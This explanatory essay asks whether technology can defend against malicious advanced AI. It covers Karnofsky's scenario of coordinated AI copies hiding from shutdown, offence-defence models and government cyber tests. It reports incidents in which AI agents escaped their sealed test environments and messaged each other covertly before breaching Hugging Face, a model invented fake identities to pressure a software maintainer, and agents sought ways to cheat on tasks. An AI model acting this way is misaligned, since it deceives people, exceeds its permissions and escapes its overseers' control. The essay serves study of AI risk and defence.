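# Whether advanced technology can defend against malicious advanced AI

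## What is a malicious advanced AI, and what would a defence have to stop?

A malicious AI is an AI system that works to cause serious harm, either because of its own goals or because a person directs it to. Most research on the danger aims at prevention. Developers try to build AI systems that do what their makers intend, and to monitor them closely enough to catch the ones that don't. Defence is for cases where prevention has failed and a highly capable system is already working against people. Other technology then has to stop it or limit the damage. Possible defences include secure computers, vaccines, physical barriers, friendly AI systems and, as a last resort, shutting down the internet.

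How well a defence would work depends on the attacker, and experts picture very different ones. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 specialists, reports that some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. It attributes the split to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

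### Terms

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more correct. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

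Neither system was malicious. A misaligned AI becomes malicious when it works to harm people in pursuit of its goal, even if it feels nothing like hatred. An AI can also be malicious without being misaligned, as when a terrorist group builds one to help it make weapons and it does exactly what the group wants.

A rogue AI is a malicious AI that acts outside anyone's control. Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, applies the term wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Much of defence has to happen between these two thresholds, when a system has escaped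 control but people can still shut it down without extreme cost.

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, uses a slightly stricter definition in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, which is systems that are better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build such systems. A superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. An attacker without that advantage can still do terrible damage, for example by releasing a plague, even if it loses every later contest.

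*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it threatens roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. A defence can reduce one kind of risk without reducing the other. Sealed shelters for a few thousand people would barely lower the death toll of a catastrophe, but they might still prevent extinction, a possibility that researchers at RAND, an American institute, have studied separately. The shelters would be little use against an AI that meant to rule the survivors.

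### Two sources of the threat

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as its designers planned. In misalignment, the system pursues something its makers did not want. They also include systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or gradual dependence on machines, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. These risks may be just as serious, but they involve no attack, so a firewall or a vaccine would not help against them.

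Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one motivated person do what once took a team of experts and a good deal of money. Bengio and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which someone instructs an AI to escape human control. That person might act from malice, from a belief that humans should have less control over AI systems, or from attachment to a particular system and a wish to free it from its restrictions. Nobody knows how common such motives are. Bengio and colleagues report that misalignment is the more common concern among researchers.

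A defender would want to know whether it faces a person using an AI or a rogue AI. Governments can threaten, trace and arrest a person, and most people with a political aim want to be alive afterwards. With a rogue AI there is nobody to arrest, but it has to find computers to run on, money and a way to stay hidden, and it is vulnerable while it gathers these. A rogue AI that needs electricity and spare parts for decades also has a reason not to wreck the power grid, whereas an AI directed by someone who wants everyone dead does not.

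Rogue AI and human misuse of AI can overlap. A rogue AI can hire people or deceive them into helping, and a person who removes an AI system's safeguards to misuse it may then lose control of it.

### Three levels of attacker

The weakest attacker worth considering is today's AI agent, which carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, often alongside many copies. The next strongest is a very large number of copies, each about as capable as a skilled human. The strongest is a superintelligence.

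One simple safeguard is the identity check that a cloud-computing company makes before renting out its machines. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models could not yet reliably get past such checks. A large population of human-level AIs could get round them by recruiting a real customer with real papers. A superintelligence might do the same, or get computing power in some way the company had not thought of. At this third level, the defender cannot list the attacks to prepare for. Safeguards that depend on the attacker not knowing something, or not being clever enough, look weakest there, while those that rest on physical limits have a better chance.

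The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the first level in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside those companies could begin a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The report is a careful outside judgement but less than an audit, because the companies could withdraw without public notice and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

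The attacker that exists in late 2026 is still at the first level, though near its upper edge. METR's president told a Senate hearing that agents can complete tasks that take human experts days (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*), and during the year agents broke into the computers of outside organisations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that the losses of control so far have occurred in cyberspace. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that AI systems cannot yet develop their own successors without people. It also relays claims from unnamed sources that unreleased models are far more capable than public ones.

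### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

AI below the third level might also threaten humanity as a whole. In the traditional argument for worry, the threat comes from a superintelligence that improves itself, breaks into computers everywhere, manipulates people at will and invents weapons that no army can counter. Anyone who doubts that such a system can exist will also doubt the argument's conclusion.

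Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that the second level is enough. He sets aside why AI systems would turn on people and supposes that they do and that they coordinate. Each AI in his example can do what a capable person can do working remotely from a computer, but has no new science or superhuman cunning.

The argument turns on a fact about costs, which is that training an AI system takes vastly more computation than running it afterwards. Karnofsky takes his figures from a study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. Training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run it for

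10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or roughly 300 million years. Spread over many machines at once, that is several hundred million copies, each working for a year.

That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's estimate is rough, and it assumes a running cost that is a tenth of Cotra's central figure. Using her central figure and changing nothing else gives about 30 million copies. Karnofsky points out that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger number than his, because they also make training much more expensive.

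The first few hundred million copies can then increase their own number. They can do well-paid work (he mentions software engineering and financial trading) and spend the proceeds on more hardware. They can also research how to run AI with less computing power, so that the same hardware runs more copies, which then do more research. He thinks there could soon be billions of them, with an economy of their own at least as large as the human one.

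The copies then need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters", a property with servers that officially belongs to human allies whom the AIs have bribed, threatened, deceived or honestly persuaded. He also imagines the AIs exploiting security holes at the company that runs them, so that its staff see hundreds of millions of diligent workers while the data centre actually serves the AIs' side. In his scenario, most of the AIs behave well and wait, because isolated uprisings would be hopeless. They act together once the headquarters has enough robots, weapons or control over other people's machines.

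Keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, he argues. If people let human-level AI use only a small share of the world's computers, any single system that escaped could expand onto the rest. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some humans and grow from there. To an outsider, this might look like an ordinary trading firm renting machines.

Recent forecasts fall above and below Karnofsky's numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that about a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. He expects swarms hundreds of times larger if companies automate AI research. Those swarms would have some hundreds of thousands of agents, far fewer than Karnofsky's figure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in lectures he and Wiblin published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*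 (2026), thinks there could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Such agents would be well past Karnofsky's second level.

### Objections to the argument

Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He compares them to a population of skilled humans, as large as our own, who live on another planet, can reach us only through the internet, and want to defeat us. He thinks we should be worried, because they could earn money, pay people, and control robots and military equipment remotely. One of the 2026 incidents gives this some support. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), an Anthropic model under test invented fake identities to press a human software maintainer into approving malicious code. This was one attempt by one model, but it does show an AI trying to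 act through a person.

A harder objection is that humans can switch AIs off because they supply the electricity and chips AIs run on. Karnofsky grants that this puts the AIs at a disadvantage, but replies that they could operate from the hidden headquarters. He adds that a general shutdown would disrupt the economy, which would by then depend on AI throughout, and that people would hesitate to attack while the threat remained ambiguous. Christiano also argues that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

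A concealed building can hold servers and generators, which helps protect a rogue AI from being unplugged. It cannot easily hold the industry that makes advanced processors, which depends on a few enormous plants and thousands of suppliers. Karnofsky's AIs build factories, but he doesn't say how long it would take them to do without human industry. Until then, a rogue AI that wanted to last would have to keep much of that industry running. This gives a defender leverage, but much less against an AI that only has to destroy, or one whose human director does not care what happens afterwards.

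A company that spends everything it has on training might be unable to afford to run the hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky replies that investors who paid for the training as a gamble would surely pay as much again once it had worked, and that computing gets cheaper anyway. This seems right, so a lack of money would at most delay the copies.

The argument depends far more on the premise that the AIs would coordinate. If the several hundred million AIs have different goals, or many of them stay loyal to people, they won't act as one army, and some will fight for the defence. Karnofsky doesn't claim to know whether they would coordinate, but he thinks it reasonably likely, without giving a number, that AIs produced by very similar training would have goals closer to one another's than to ours. Their numbers wouldn't guarantee victory either. If a force equal to a twentieth of the world's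 workforce were discovered early, it would face everyone else, who would have an unusually strong common interest in winning. So the argument shows that human-level AI could become an opponent on the scale of a civilisation, but not that it would win.

### Where a defence can meet the attack

Whatever its level, a malicious AI needs some route to affect the physical world or the people in it. It could break into computers and turn them against their owners, or shut down the power, water and hospitals that depend on them. It could persuade, defraud or blackmail people, and might even take control of a government this way. It could design a disease and get someone to make it. It could take over existing weapons and robots or have new ones built. The most speculative route is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines by placing molecules exactly. It is central to a well-known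 takeover scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI could also combine these routes. For example, it might steal money by breaking into computers, use the money to hire a laboratory, and lie to the laboratory about what the order is for.

Defenders can try to stop an attack by a malicious AI at three points. Before the AI gets loose, the company building it can improve its training, testing and monitoring. When the AI attempts harm, the attempt can fail because the network is secure or the population is immune. After the AI has spread, people have to find and remove its copies, or cut them off from power and communications. The question of whether other technologies can defend against a malicious AI concerns the second and third points. Work at the first point is prevention, which has its own large literature.

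One reason not to rely on the first point alone is that it hardly exists when the person misusing an AI also owns it. Even where it does exist, it is under strain. METR's president told the Senate that agents now act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that halting the attack on Hugging Face does not guarantee that humans can reliably keep today's agents under control.

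According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control requires a capable system, a tendency to use its abilities harmfully, and surroundings that give it the opportunity. Defence here means changing only the surroundings, which they divide into how critical the systems within the AI's reach are, what channels it has to the world, and what it has permission to do. At the moment of attack, a defender may still be able to limit all of these, because the hospital network or laboratory is under its control. Once an AI has spread, many of the machines it runs on belong to other people in other countries, who may be using those machines for something essential.

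## Does advanced technology favour the attacker or the defender?

The offence-defence balance measures how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. If a bank has to spend ten pounds on security for every pound that robbers spend, the balance favours the robbers. A society with far more money and people than a rogue AI can expect to hold out if the balance favours defenders, but if it favours attackers strongly enough, even a small force of AI systems could do terrible damage to that society.

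The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent on holding it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) extend the idea to other kinds of conflict and point out that each balance is specific to an objective, a form of attack and a set of opponents. So it might be hard for a malicious AI to break into a country's computers but easy for the same AI to infect its people.

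### Why the balance tilts

Attackers are usually thought to have the advantage because they need to find only one gap, while defenders have to close them all. Attackers also choose when to strike, and can rehearse on their own copy of the target's software. Grey and Segerie add that AI could carry out an attack in minutes instead of weeks, before any human defender responds, and that many organisations struggle with even basic security.

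The defender has advantages too. It knows its own systems, because it owns the source code and network plans that an attacker has to work out from outside. It can act first, by searching a program for flaws before anyone runs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Google, whose AI found a bug in the SQLite database engine in time for it to be fixed before release. Defenders also usually have more resources. The paper cites a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025.

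The argument that an attacker needs to find only one gap is also weaker than it sounds. Most serious break-ins take several steps, and an intruder that trips an alarm at any of them may lose everything it has gained. A rogue AI that has to stay hidden for months must avoid setting off any alarm in that time.

Some defenders lack these advantages. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install security fixes. They argue that these organisations have mostly avoided attack because vulnerable companies outnumber skilled criminals. AI would remove that shortage of attackers. Google could then have the advantage over its attackers while a small water company had no hope of defending itself, even if both could buy the same technology.

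### Spending more on both sides

The balance can change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border gives the defender little protection, because the attacker can go round it, so paying for a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better against the German invasion of 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

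Their model of software works in a similar way. Attackers look for zero-days, which are flaws that the defender does not know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts A units of effort into searching and the defender puts in D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and zero with ten. Increasing both sides' effort equally therefore helps the attacker up to five units each and the defender after that.

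Garfinkel and Dafoe derive this result by assuming that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until none are left. They also tried versions with related discoveries and diminishing returns, and the pattern held. They treat better AI tools for finding flaws as an increase in effort on both sides, which would help attackers up to some point and defenders after it, though nobody knows where that point lies.

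### An illustration with 100 flaws

A small variation on the model shows how good the defender has to be. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real system. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw independently with the same probability p. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one such flaw is

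1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance p of finding each flaw | Chance that the attacker holds a flaw the defender missed | Expected number of such flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 9.5% | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the second, both sides become fifty times better at finding flaws, and the defender is much worse off. At p = 0.99, the risk is merely back where it started. It falls below 10% only when the defender misses no more than one flaw in a thousand. Bigger systems are even harder to defend. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, an attacker at p = 0.999 would almost certainly find some that the defender missed, about ten on average.

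The example assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only nine in ten, the attacker has about ten open flaws to choose from even at p = 0.999, and the chance that at least one flaw is open is over 99.99%. Slow repair is common. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Software also keeps changing, and new features, suppliers' updates and sometimes repairs introduce new flaws. A defender can only make software safe if it finds flaws faster than programmers add them. AI also helps programmers write code faster, so there will be more to check.

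The assumption of equal skill matters most when the attacker is a malicious AI. An attacker that finds 99% of flaws will almost certainly get one it can use if the defender finds 90%. That chance falls to about 5% if the attacker finds half the flaws and the defender finds 99.9%. The two sides may also find the same flaws, especially if they use similar AI tools, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender. A superintelligent attacker would undermine this advantage, because it might find every flaw the defender finds and many more.

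However, attackers often need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days. Suppose a system has four independent layers of protection, each like the system in the example, and the attacker needs a flaw in every one. The attacker's chance of getting through is about 1 in 12,000 at p = 0.999, but success is almost certain at p = 0.5. Extra layers therefore add a lot of protection once each layer is nearly sound, but very little before that.

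### Disease, explosives and adaptable attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough for rising investment to favour attack first and defence later. Attacks on a fully defended point must fail. With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a weak point. The attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them. Software can meet these conditions because a given program has a finite number of flaws.

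Missile defence probably doesn't meet them, since interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if there were enough of them to fill the sky. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A),

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the target. Say P is 0.8, Q is 1, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Then 4% of missiles get through. That is 4 hits from 100 missiles and 40 from 1,000. Spending more on both sides only makes things worse for the defender. Drones might be different, because a defensive swarm can hover around its target and perhaps fill the air there, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain of this.

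Ordinary explosives seem more like missiles than software. A bomb works by brute energy, so there may be no flaw to find and fix. A city also has too many crowded places to guard them all fully. If bombers and guards both doubled their budgets, there would probably be more explosions.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but there are reasons to doubt that disease follows the same pattern as software. Vaccinating eight billion people takes far longer than sending out a software patch. The number of possible pathogens is also practically unlimited, so a vaccine against one may not protect against the next. Measures that block a whole route of infection, such as cleaning the air in buildings, come closer to covering every point of attack.

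Even in computing, much of security consists of watching for intruders, and intruders learn to avoid being noticed. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model around this. The chance of a breach is

q₀h ÷ (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)).

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment in AI, s scales the usefulness of that investment, and δ is how effective each unit of it is. When the attacker invests in AI, h goes up and δ goes down. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that q₀ is 10% and δds is 9. The chance of a breach is then about 1%. If the attacker's AI makes attacks three times as strong, the chance rises to about 3%. If it also makes the defences a third as effective, the chance is nearly 8%.

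In this model the attacker gains more from adapting when there is more defence to wear down. The defender most needs warnings in one place to help it detect attacks elsewhere. Having more places to protect gives the attacker no extra advantage if this information is shared perfectly. Without any sharing, the protection at each place shrinks towards nothing as the defender's effort is spread more thinly. Bono expects organisations to share too little because they benefit from shared warnings whether or not they contribute, though he argues this informally rather than deriving it from the model. He also notes that sharing can't stop an attacker from getting in through a compromised supplier, though it may help to catch the attacker afterwards.

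Bono's model is purely theoretical, but it gives some reason to doubt that defenders can simply outspend their attackers. Removing weaknesses looks like a better investment than watching for intruders, at least against an attacker that learns quickly, because an attacker can learn to evade a monitoring system but can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists.

### Can the balance be steered?

If the balance depends on which technologies exist, people might be able to change it by choosing what to develop first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

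The order in which technologies are developed matters partly because bans seldom last for ever. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has had wide support, but America's attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption largely failed because code is easy to copy. Advanced AI resembles both cases, since training a frontier system takes an enormous data centre but the finished system is a file that is easy to copy.

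Sandberg gives vaccines as an example of how developing technologies in a different order could have helped. There is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. A protective technology can defend against a dangerous one, make it safer, or replace it with something less harmful.

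Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from 2019, is more pessimistic. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The standard example is a world in which people can make nuclear bombs from household ingredients. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing crime and at governing itself globally.

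Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He points out that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune. But he also allows for recipes that almost no defence could stop, such as an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth. He finds that example implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines. He thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day and that superintelligence would speed this up, but he acknowledges that this is an opinion given without the detailed argument.

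If some dangers have no defence, we can only prevent them, whatever order technologies are invented in. Bostrom's remedies include policing intrusive enough to catch almost anyone who tries to cause such harm, which many people would find frightening in itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make the world safer without such policing. In a 2023 essay he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means building technologies that favour defence and don't concentrate power, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. In a 2025 follow-up he accepted that speeding up defence may not be enough if superintelligence arrives within a few years. He considered legal liability for harm done with AI and, as a stronger measure, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

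All these proposals face the difficulty that many technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both attack and defence. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, John von Neumann wrote that it is never possible to separate "the lions from the lambs". A program that finds flaws so that they can be repaired can also help an attacker exploit them. The balance between the two uses varies, however. An air filter is of very little use to an attacker, while the effect of a flaw-finding program depends greatly on who gets it first.

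In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also treat dual use as a central problem, and see biology as an area where attackers may have the advantage. They discuss resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as one approach to managing the risks, but make no policy recommendations. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly aim to reduce the harm that an AI capability does at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

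### How long defenders have to prepare

Defenders need time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when the most advanced systems show what bad actors will soon be able to do and when those actors can do it. Defenders can use this period to repair systems, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery.

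The buffer eventually runs out because the cost of matching any given level of AI ability falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, she says, inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

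Toner would still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for a while, because delay gives defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasting also gives them more time, by letting them start earlier.

One rough measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from misusing it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that recent open models match the cyberattack skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The Decoder reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run.

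The lag in general ability is about as short. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. This lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These averages may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are for the most dangerous work. The Decoder reports that in tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, did much worse than the best American models on offensive cyber tasks and couldn't complete the hardest ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the tasks it could do. The newsletter Interconnects also warns that Epoch's index relies on simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that companies train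 their models to use. Four to seven months is a fair working figure, but the lag could be much longer for a particular kind of attack.

Toner's buffer can also start before a closed model is released, if its developers foresee the danger. Even so, a few months is not long. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send out the update within days, but a hospital or water company that depends on twenty-year-old equipment can't replace it in half a year, and may not even have a budget for it by then. Toner is not optimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

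The buffer exists because defenders have better AI than attackers, or at least get it sooner. This is a reasonable assumption when the attacker is a terrorist group waiting for a good enough open model, but not when the attacker is itself the most advanced AI system. Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people. A frontier system that goes rogue has its full abilities from the first day, and the best AI the defenders have left may be no better. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the attacker would win such a contest. Defenders would then have to rely largely on whatever they had built or repaired beforehand.

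## Can computer networks be defended against an AI attacker?

People have already had to defend computer networks against AI attackers, so the evidence is better here than for most other defences. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected them with help from its own AI and cut them off within days, but by then they had administrator access to part of its systems. Government testers have also measured how far AI models get through simulated networks, and a public contest has measured how well AI repairs software. I take these results to mean that a well-run organisation can limit the damage from today's agents and that a badly run one is in serious danger. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

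### The race to close a flaw

A security flaw usually goes through four stages. Someone finds it, someone works out how to attack through it, the software's maker writes a fix, and everyone who runs the software installs the fix. An attacker is ready after the second stage, but a defender is safe only after the fourth, which AI has done the least to speed up.

AI has sped up the search for flaws. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any of these before April 2025, and two years before the evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

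AI also makes it quicker to turn a known flaw into an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, on 19 July agents inside OpenAI's own research network took a published attack on a recently disclosed flaw, adapted it to the machine they were running on, and gained full control of that machine. They didn't need to find a new flaw because the machine was still running the vulnerable version.

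AI can also write fixes, though it seems to be somewhat worse at this than at finding flaws. Installing the fixes depends mostly on people and schedules. A hospital, for example, has to check that an update won't break its equipment, wait for a quiet hour and restart the machines. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to learn where the flaw was.

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day, attackers need 20 days to turn the announcement into a working attack, and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' 20 days to one, the company is exposed for 29 days, even though it installs the fix as quickly as before. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to install the fix within 11 days.

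Fixing a flaw quickly may not stop an AI attacker for long either. On 26 June 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service and taken it down. It blocked the flaw within about a day, reported it to the service's maker on 6 July, and restarted its tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began using a different unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

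### Simulated attacks on a company network

Exercises on single flaws leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult, so AISI also tests whole attacks on practice networks. One such network, The Last Ones, imitates a company's. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

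In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute adds results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | Average steps completed, where AISI gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | |
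| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | |

The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second practice network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves, so the result is relevant to power and water supplies as well as offices.

Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the table doesn't show which of the last three models is the best attacker. It does show that a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end without help. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, which suggests that an attacker with more money would do better.

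A bigger limitation is that these networks had no security staff and lacked common defensive tools, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to.

Fairly weak monitoring could defeat a long attack, provided that someone acts on the alarm. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has the same independent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. If that chance is 2%, the attacker completes all 32 steps about half the time, since 0.98^32 is roughly 0.52. At 5% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 10% only 3% of the time. An attacker with hundreds of copies can try repeatedly, but each failure gives the defender another warning.

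AI attackers are improving quickly. AISI uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate the length of job, measured in a human expert's time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. AISI doesn't know whether their results mark a new, faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the set is now too easy to measure the best models properly. Companies have since released stronger models.

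### The attack on Hugging Face

The July intrusion is the best evidence so far of what happens when AI attackers target a real company with a security team. It started by accident, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability. Two models took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

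Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

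OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found that they could leave messages for one another through the shared package service. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, fewer than the thousand Kokotajlo estimated.

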